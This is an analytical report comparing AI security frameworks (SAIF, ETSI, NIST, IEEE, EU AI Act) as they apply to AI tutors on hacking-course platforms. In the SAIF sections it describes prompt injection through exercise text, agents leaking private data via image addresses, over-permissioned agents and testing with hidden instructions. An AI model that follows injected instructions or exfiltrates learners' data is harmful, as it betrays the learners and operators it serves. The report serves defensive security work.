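Model source tampering means changing a model's code, its weights (internal numbers) or the software it depends on. For a rented model, preventing this is the maker's job.

A platform that runs a downloaded model should take four steps, which correspond to Google's four controls. Its engineers should load the model with software that rejects file formats that can run code. They should check the file's signature or fingerprint before each release. Only the release system should be able to replace the file. The engineers also need a list of which model version runs where, so they can quickly find every copy of a version that turns out to be unsafe. CoSAI (2026) lists separate guidance on signing models and related files, and plans a scale for rating how well an organisation protects them.

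The LiteLLM compromise doesn't fit this risk well, because the package connected applications to models and wasn't part of any model. Two of Google's other risks come closer. "Insecure integrated component" covers flaws in libraries that interact with a model, but its only listed control is to restrict the agent's permissions, and code that steals keys from the server doesn't need those permissions. "Model deployment tampering" calls for secure-by-default tools, but consumers need that control only if they store models.

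CoSAI acknowledges that its map does not show supply chain threats individually because they can affect nearly every stage, and lists this as future work.

In the meantime, the platform's engineers have to rely on Google's general advice about software supply chains and vulnerability management. They can pin the version of every package and review updates before installing them. They can also set a spending limit on the tutor's model key and keep it out of the labs. A platform that had pinned an older version of LiteLLM would not have installed the backdoored versions automatically, although these steps would not have made LiteLLM itself safe.

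### Prompt injection

Google describes prompt injection as an inherent risk because models can confuse instructions with data. Its launch announcement was more optimistic, comparing the problem to SQL injection and suggesting that established defences such as input sanitisation could be adapted. The comparison is limited because language models don't keep instructions and data separate. With a database, a programmer can send the command and a visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Google now also recommends marking system instructions with special control tokens, which may help a model distinguish them from data but doesn't guarantee that it will.

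The model's maker has to train it to resist attacks. The platform's developers have three tasks:

- Check everything the tutor reads, including files, documents and terminal output, as well as the chat.
- Check the tutor's replies, since students often got solutions from SENSAI by asking ordinary questions.
- Hide instructions in the output of a test exercise, see whether the tutor follows them, and repeat the test whenever the model or system prompt changes.

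Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks directly whether an organisation has tested its agent in this way.

Google makes both the operator and the provider responsible, so each may rely on the other. An operator might count on the provider's filter, which helped in Maiorano's experiment, and then ask the provider to relax it because it blocks coursework. Someone has to notice that relaxing the filter weakens the protection the operator was counting on.

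CoSAI has tried to solve this problem in a separate document, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). According to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, the framework divides an AI system into five layers and names exactly one responsible party for each component. A training company could do the same in its contract by stating who sets the provider's filter, who may change it and how much notice the other side gets.

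### Sensitive data disclosure

Google's page on risks lists three controls for sensitive data disclosure, but its page on controls links eight controls to that risk. The longer list is more useful to a training platform because it includes telling users about the risk and limiting what an agent can access.

The model's maker should keep personal data out of training where it can. Most of the other work belongs to the platform:

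- Developers send the tutor only the context it needs, and remove passwords and keys from terminal history first.
- The privacy team sets a date for deleting conversations, which Skillable's published terms left blank.
- The course page tells learners what the tutor can see before they open it, and lets them switch the extra context off.

Google also says that organisations should use prompts and logs in compliance with users' consent. A platform that adopted SAIF by contract would need to know which learners had agreed to which uses. TryHackMe and NoScope have not publicly explained this. PortSwigger, which does not rely on consent for its marked labs, might meet its legal duties and still fall short of SAIF's wording.

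An AI agent can also leak data when a browser displays its reply. Google warns that an agent could put private information into the address of an image. When the learner's browser loads the image, it sends that information to whoever controls the address. Other unsafe output can run as code in the browser, the type of flaw behind the Canvas breach.

A hacking tutor has to show students working examples of such code, so its developers can't delete it from the chatbot's replies as an ordinary service could. They need to display the code as plain text and stop replies from loading external images. They should do the same on the screens where staff read conversation logs.

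All of this concerns data leaked through queries to a model, but a stolen instructor account could reveal the same conversations without any query. Google's primer assumes that an organisation already has access control and network security, and the list of controls gives incident response and threat detection only one sentence each. An operator who followed only the detailed AI advice would still be exposed to a phishing email like the one at SANS.

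### An agent with too many permissions

Google makes consumers responsible for rogue actions, so the platform can't leave this risk to the model's maker. Google's current list of controls adds observability to the three in the table.

The lab team should give a tutor that runs commands a separate identity for each learner's session. That identity should work only in that learner's lab, stop working when the lab closes, and have no access to the control layer. Google recommends that permissions also depend on the task, so a tutor helping with a password exercise might be able to read one log file but not change the machine's network settings.

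The developers should require the learner's approval before a command changes anything. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. A simple description such as "update customer record" may hide what the software will do, and people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. The tutor should therefore show the exact command, but a beginner may not understand it, so the lab team should set permissions that are safe even if the learner approves everything.

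For observability, the platform should record each command, what the tutor had read before suggesting it and whether the learner approved it. It should store this record outside the lab, where neither the learner nor an intruder in the lab can edit it. However, Google warns that logs of entire interactions can become a vulnerable store of sensitive data. The platform can reduce this risk by deleting the surrounding conversations sooner than the commands.

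### Where SAIF does not fit a hacking course

Google wrote SAIF for organisations that want all their systems to be secure, but a practice lab is insecure on purpose. Google's vulnerability management control calls for continual testing of products for security problems. A scanner testing DVWA would report the vulnerabilities that the lab is meant to teach.

The conflict is sharper in courses on AI security. Students at Portland State University attack an AI agent that passes retrieved text to its model unfiltered. Under SAIF, the agent's developer should block malicious input, but doing so would stop the exercise from working.

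An operator can deal with this by treating every lab as untrusted and applying SAIF's controls at its boundary. The exercise author lists the deliberate flaws, and staff treat any other flaw as a real vulnerability. An AI model that students are meant to attack needs its own account and key, so a successful attack can't use up the tutor's budget or reach its documents. SAIF gives no specific advice on isolating such a lab, so the operator would have to add measures such as separate cloud accounts and blocked outbound traffic.

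Google's input control blocks or restricts "adversarial queries", which on a hacking course could include a large share of learners' honest questions. Its application access control is easier to adapt because it covers which resources a user may reach and for what purpose. A platform can authorise a learner to attack one machine and nothing else, as TryHackMe's rules do.

Someone also has to decide which attacks are part of a lesson. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide to putting the framework into practice, recommends a team drawn from security, legal, privacy, engineering and several other departments. It doesn't mention teachers or exercise authors, though they could join as the owners of the "business use case". A training platform should include them, because a security engineer may not know whether a suspicious question comes from the coursework.

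SAIF also has no numerical thresholds. The general questionnaire asks whether an organisation has "robust" access controls without defining the word. The questionnaire for agents asks whether the agent checks incoming requests for attacks. An operator could answer yes using either pattern matching, which missed most attacks in Maiorano's benchmark, or NeMo's balanced setting, which missed none. Neither questionnaire asks how many legitimate requests a filter blocks.

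There is a reasonable case for leaving out numerical limits, since Google's guide tells organisations to match their controls to the risk of each use, and a limit that suits a bank could make a hacking tutor useless. An operator therefore has to set its own limits. For example, it might decide that a guardrail may block at most one in 100 legitimate questions from its students, and that staff must be able to cancel a stolen model key within 15 minutes. These figures are only illustrations, but staff could test whether a platform meets them. NeMo's balanced setting would clearly fail the first.

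### What outside assessments have found

*STRIDE-AI* (2026), which proposes a rival method for assessing AI security, criticises SAIF as architectural guidance tied to proprietary infrastructure. Google Cloud, by contrast, calls SAIF's controls "technology-agnostic", though it also advises on implementing them with its own products.

Google has the better argument about the controls themselves. None of the 24 names a Google product, and Immersive or Skillable could apply them to models from OpenAI or Microsoft. The criticism of the accompanying material is stronger. The launch announcement used Google's own services as examples, and a small platform may find step-by-step instructions easier to get if it is a Google customer.

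Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to draft about 1,700 possible threats to systems in which several AI agents work together, had an expert review them, and organised the results into 193 items. They then scored 16 frameworks on how well each covered every item. "Google SecAI", which appears to mean SAIF, scored 44.0%. OWASP's guidance on agents scored highest, at 65.3%.

These percentages may overstate coverage. The paper uses a three-point scale with an expected average of at least 2, so the scale probably runs from 1 to 3. If the percentages are shares of the maximum score, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%, and SAIF's 44.0% would be close to the bottom of the scale. This would also explain how the leading framework can score 65.3% even though, according to the paper, no framework covers most of any category.

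The comparison is also of little relevance to a typical tutor, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left out threats already known from single AI models, and a tutor such as SENSAI is a single model with no tools. It would be more relevant to a platform where one agent tutors, another builds labs and a third marks the work. Even there, it would show only whether a framework mentions a threat, not whether it offers a defence that works.

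No published study appears to measure whether organisations that adopt SAIF have fewer breaches. Such a study would be difficult because Google does not collect answers to its questionnaires, so they cannot be used to identify adopters. SAIF sets no thresholds, so two companies could both say they follow it while doing very different things. Companies that adopt a voluntary framework may also have better security already. Google's guide recommends judging controls by whether they lower risk, but gives no method for measuring that.

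## What IEEE, NIST and other standards ask

SAIF doesn't cover how to isolate practice labs and sets no numerical limits. An operator might look to standards bodies for both, since a customer can cite a standard by number in a contract. The engineering association IEEE, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European standards body ETSI have all worked on AI security, but only ETSI has finished a standard on the security of AI systems in general, and that standard doesn't mention practice labs.

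### IEEE's standards and unfinished projects

No IEEE standard appears to cover the security of an AI teaching platform as a whole. "IEEE guidance" can also refer to the journal articles, conference papers and reports that IEEE publishes. A journal article presents its authors' findings and advice, which a few specialists have reviewed. For a standard, IEEE approves a project, a working group writes a draft, members vote on it and a board approves the result. A "P" before a standard's number normally means the project is unfinished.

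The scope of IEEE's P3395, *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, lists malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. These are far from the daily problems of a chatbot on a hacking course, although P3395 has the most promising title for someone running an AI tutor. The white paper *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024) has the project's number in its title but is only background for it.

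IEEE's *Standard for Secure and Trusted Learning Systems*, P2834, covers only student data management and privacy protection in online learning. A companion, IEEE's *Standard for Digital Forensics on Trusted Learning Systems*, covers audit trails and the preservation of evidence for investigators. IEEE's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance*, P7004, is meant to offer methods that an organisation can be certified against. Its offshoot, P7004.1, covers live virtual classrooms and, according to IEEE, includes wording that schools can use in requests for proposals.

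Some published standards apply to only one part of a platform. IEEE 1876-2019 defines how to store, find and access online laboratories as learning materials. IEEE 2830-2021 sets security requirements for training a model on encrypted data from several sources through a trusted third party (IEEE, 2021). It might suit training providers that want to pool learners' records, but not a platform that rents a finished model.

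IEEE also has a family of projects, numbered P2247, that mainly concern how to describe and evaluate adaptive instructional systems, which adjust lessons to each learner. Its standard 9274.1.1, published in 2023, defines a common format for learning records known as xAPI. The format helps programs read each other's records but doesn't prevent intruders from reading them.

| Document | Subject | Status |
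|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7002-2022 | Privacy process for personal data | Published April 2022 |
| IEEE 1876-2019 | Online laboratories | Published |
| IEEE 2830-2021 | Training on pooled, encrypted data | Published October 2021 |
| P3395 | Safeguards for AI models | Project approved September 2023, unpublished |
| P2834 | Student data in online learning | Project approved May 2025, unpublished |
| P7004 | Child and student data governance | Project approved June 2020, unpublished |
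| P7004.1 | Live virtual classrooms | Project approved June 2020, still in development in 2024 |
| Center for Secure Design list | Flaws in software design | Report from 2014, not a standard |

An operator choosing a tutor now can't wait for the unfinished standards. IEEE 7002, the privacy standard, took more than five years from project approval to publication. At that pace, P3395 would appear in early 2029.

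### What the privacy standard and the design list ask

IEEE 7002 is the published IEEE standard most directly relevant to learners' records. It sets requirements for an engineering process to protect the personal data of employees, customers and other users (IEEE, 2022). Its main tool is the privacy impact assessment, which a team uses first to find where a system needs privacy controls and later to confirm that the controls are in place. The standard also includes procedures and checklists that an organisation can use to assess its own practices.

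Suppose a platform's tutor reads terminal history, as SENSAI does. In the first step, the team might find that the history can include passwords and learners' names, and decide to strip out the passwords and delete each conversation after a period it can justify, such as 90 days. In the second step, someone types a dummy password in a lab and checks that it never reaches the model, then looks for conversations older than 90 days. This process should catch when a platform's terms give no retention period, as Skillable's don't, but it wouldn't test whether a learner can trick the tutor.

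The Center for Secure Design's list covers attacks more directly. IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Center for Secure Design* (2014) announced ten recommendations, which came from a workshop of specialists from companies and universities. The full report, *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), is much older than today's chatbots, but several of its recommendations apply to them:

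- **Separate data from instructions.** Language models can't fully do this. When designers can't avoid a risky interface, Arce and colleagues tell them to wrap it in a safer one and tightly limit what the data can set in motion. For a tutor, this means assuming that hidden text will sometimes steer it, and restricting the commands it can run.
- **Never assume trust.** Designers should treat anything from a machine they don't control as compromised until they have checked it. A learner may fully control a practice machine, so a marking program that runs there can be made to report a pass.
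- **Ask for proof of identity again before critical actions.** Helme gave similar advice after the Canvas breach. Arce and colleagues add that constant password prompts teach people to type their password whenever something asks for it, which makes them easier to phish.
- **Plan for change.** An operator should be able to switch off a compromised part. If someone poisons the tutor's documents the night before an exam, staff could disable the tutor and leave the labs running.

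The list is advice that nobody can be certified against, but it is more useful to a designer than the scope of P3395 because it describes what to build.

### NIST's taxonomy, control overlays and range guide

In March 2025, NIST, a US government agency, finalised a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and their mitigations, according to NIST's *AI Research*. The taxonomy gives attacks agreed names and includes an index of attacks and mitigations. It doesn't tell an operator which defences to install, but a university could use it to ask a supplier which of the listed attacks the supplier has tested its tutor against, instead of asking whether the tutor is "secure".

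NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems of all kinds. A control overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The generative overlay would suit an AI tutor that only talks, and the single-agent overlay would suit one that runs commands in a lab.

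Neither is available yet. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, and planned to issue a full draft by the end of the fiscal quarter that closed in June. In late October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still contained only the outline. The project had dropped "AI" from its name that month after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

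In one of the outline's two examples, a company's model reads job applicants' CVs, predicts who will succeed and learns from the results of later interviews. This resembles a platform that uses AI to assess learners, because in both cases strangers supply the text and have a reason to manipulate the outcome.

The outline works through 11 sample controls. These three would affect a training platform:

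- **Least privilege:** the training process, the running model and the monitoring software each get their own identity, with access only to the data they need.
- **Vulnerability scanning:** staff scan the system at deployment and after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline.
- **Detecting unauthorised commands:** software checks incoming data for system commands, much as it would check for SQL injection.

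The last control would cause constant false alarms on a hacking course. NIST treats a submitted command as a sign of an attack even if it can't run, because the attacker may learn from the response. But it also expects organisations to tailor the controls, so an operator could limit alarms to commands that reach a system outside the learner's lab.

A larger obstacle for small companies is that the outline assumes an organisation has already adopted NIST's "moderate" baseline, a broad set of ordinary security controls. Five of the 11 sample controls belong to that baseline, and the overlay only adds AI-specific advice to them. A start-up that applied the overlay alone could monitor its model well but leave staff accounts badly protected. NIST asked reviewers whether the assumption was reasonable.

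The NIST document most relevant to practice labs is *The Cyber Range: A Guide*, from NICE, the agency's programme for cybersecurity education. It explains the uses, features and types of cyber range to buyers and teachers. It does not specify security controls, so operators still have to work out isolation measures such as separate cloud accounts.

### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) comes closest to a general standard for an AI tutor. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal, and each contains specific provisions. To conform, an organisation must meet the provisions worded with "shall", while those worded with "should" are recommendations.

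These "shall" provisions would change what many training platforms do:

- The tutor may have only those permissions on other systems that it needs in order to work, and someone must assess their risks.
- Developers must keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts.
- Anyone who plans to use a released model must run evaluations on it again, even if the maker has already done so.
- The operator must tell users in an accessible way how it uses and stores their data, including whether employees review it or a model trains on it.
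- The operator must tell users about AI security threats that the developers can't resolve.

If TryHackMe had adopted the standard, and if NoScope's agent uses learners' records, the rule on telling users about their data would have required the company to answer much of what its critics asked in March 2026. The unusual rule on unresolved threats would require a platform to warn learners that text in an exercise might mislead the tutor, because no developer can fully prevent prompt injection. On a security course, this warning could also teach learners about prompt injection.

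ETSI also assigns responsibility differently from Google, which treats a company that builds a tutor on a rented model as a consumer. ETSI's "Developers" include anyone who creates or adapts an AI system, and its "System Operators" run one. A training company that writes the system prompt, connects a document store and runs the tutor is probably both a Developer and a System Operator.

ETSI's standard also covers the document store better than SAIF does. Like Google, ETSI defines data poisoning as tampering with training data, but it also makes "Data Custodians" responsible for the integrity of any data an AI system needs to function, which would include the documents a tutor retrieves. Data Custodians must keep an inventory of their assets and have ways to authenticate them and track versions.

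The ETSI standard has no exception for an AI model that students are supposed to attack. It requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but the agent at Portland State University is deliberately vulnerable to them. The standard is not designed for academics who build AI systems only for research and never deploy them, but an exercise that a class uses every term is hard to describe as undeployed research. An operator could exclude the target model from the declared scope and treat it as part of the lab.

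Like SAIF, ETSI leaves the operator to set its own limits for bypass and false positive rates.

### Which documents have legal force

None of the IEEE, NIST or ETSI documents binds a private training company by itself. National standards bodies in Europe, not companies, had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian body's entry for the standard, lists no linked directive or regulation. NIST states that its overlays are optional and that organisations may use as much or as little of them as they like. However, US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 controls to most of their own systems, so a company that trains federal staff may find those controls in its contract.

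Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to mislead the model and attacks on confidential data. This duty doesn't apply to educational AI yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

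As Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes, an AI system isn't high-risk just because a school uses it. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating in tests. It also covers some decisions about employees. On a training platform, the likely results are:

| Use of AI | Likely to be high-risk? |
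|---|---|
| Explaining an error message | Probably not |
| Choosing the next exercise from a learner's results | Possibly, because it uses an evaluation to steer learning |
| Marking an exam for a college qualification | Probably |
| Scoring staff so that an employer can decide promotions | Probably, under the rules on employment |

The education rules refer to educational and vocational training institutions, and it is unclear whether a commercial site that teaches hacking counts as one. A platform with business customers could still be covered if an employer uses its scores for performance evaluation or promotion, which Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists among the high-risk uses.

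Many systems may be exempt from the duty, because a system on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system launched before the deadline could stay outside the Act indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to an AI examiner. But platforms often replace their models, and moving an examiner to a new model might count as a significant change. Until regulators clarify this, an operator that plans to keep upgrading would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

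Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, users must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, so an AI tutor can't be presented as a human instructor. Data protection law covers learners' personal data whether or not the AI is high-risk.

### How the documents compare

In this table, "specific" means that a document has detailed provisions for that part of a platform, "general" means that only its broader rules apply to it, and "silent" means that none of its rules do. Ratings for unfinished work are based on its published scope or outline.

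| Document | Model | Data | Practice labs | Control layer | Learners' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Specific | Specific | Silent | General | General |
| NIST taxonomy | Specific | Specific | Silent | Silent | General |
| NIST overlays (outline) | Specific, for predictive AI | Specific | General | General | General |
| IEEE 7002 | Silent | General | Silent | Silent | Specific |
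| IEEE P3395 (unfinished) | General | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| IEEE P2834 (unfinished) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Specific |
| Center for Secure Design list | General | General | General | Specific | General |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk only) | Specific | Specific | Silent | General | Silent |

None of the documents gives specific guidance on practice labs. NIST's overlays and the design list cover labs only through general rules for computer systems, which assume that the owner wants to remove vulnerabilities. Lab operators will get more practical help from cloud providers' instructions on roles and accounts, and from Datadog's advice for its own vulnerable environments.

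### Whether overlapping frameworks help a small provider

When frameworks overlap, the same work can count towards several of them. Suppose a company with five employees keeps one register for its tutor, recording the model's version, every change to the system prompt, who approved each document in the store and what the tutor may do in a lab. The register would cover much of ETSI's inventory and audit trail, the baseline configuration in NIST's outline and SAIF's inventory. The company could also use it after an incident to find out what had changed.

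The documents use different names for the same company, so someone has to read them and translate between them. A firm that had completed SAIF's list for model consumers might think it was finished and miss the duties that ETSI gives to developers. The EU has reduced the paperwork for smaller companies. According to Mondaq, those with fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue or assets get simpler technical documentation and proportionate assessments under the AI Act. These measures reduce the cost of showing compliance more than the cost of securing the system.

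Agreement between frameworks can also be weaker evidence than it looks. ETSI cites Google's guide to SAIF, the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails. When ETSI and Google recommend the same control, one may have taken it from the other, and neither has measured whether it prevents breaches.

A small provider would do best to start with the ETSI standard, which is finished, free and 16 pages long. The provider can follow the Center for Secure Design's guidance on logins and permissions, and use IEEE 7002 for learners' records. It can leave the NIST overlays until the generative AI volume appears, unless a customer asks for them.

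### What a certificate can show

Certification means that an assessor has checked an organisation or product against a written standard. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, shows that a company has a working system for identifying and handling risks, but not that a particular chatbot resists attack. TS 104 216, a companion to ETSI's standard, explains how to assess AI systems against it. An assessor could use it to check that a training platform has an inventory, an incident plan and a record of security tests.

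The same assessment would show less about how well the defences work, because a tutor could have a complete record of its security tests even if it had failed half of them. A buyer should therefore ask for both the certificate and the test results, including how many legitimate security questions the guardrail blocked.

The certificate's scope matters just as much, because one that covers the tutor may leave out the labs. An assessor also can't examine a practice machine that is missing from the inventory. Tutors change quickly, and ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. A certificate issued before a change of model therefore gives little assurance about the tutor that learners now use.

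Buyers can check some claims in a few minutes. A supplier that claims certification under P3395 or P2834 must be mistaken, because IEEE hasn't published either standard. A claim to comply with IEEE 7002 could be true, but it may be based on the supplier's own checklist, so the buyer should ask who did the assessment.
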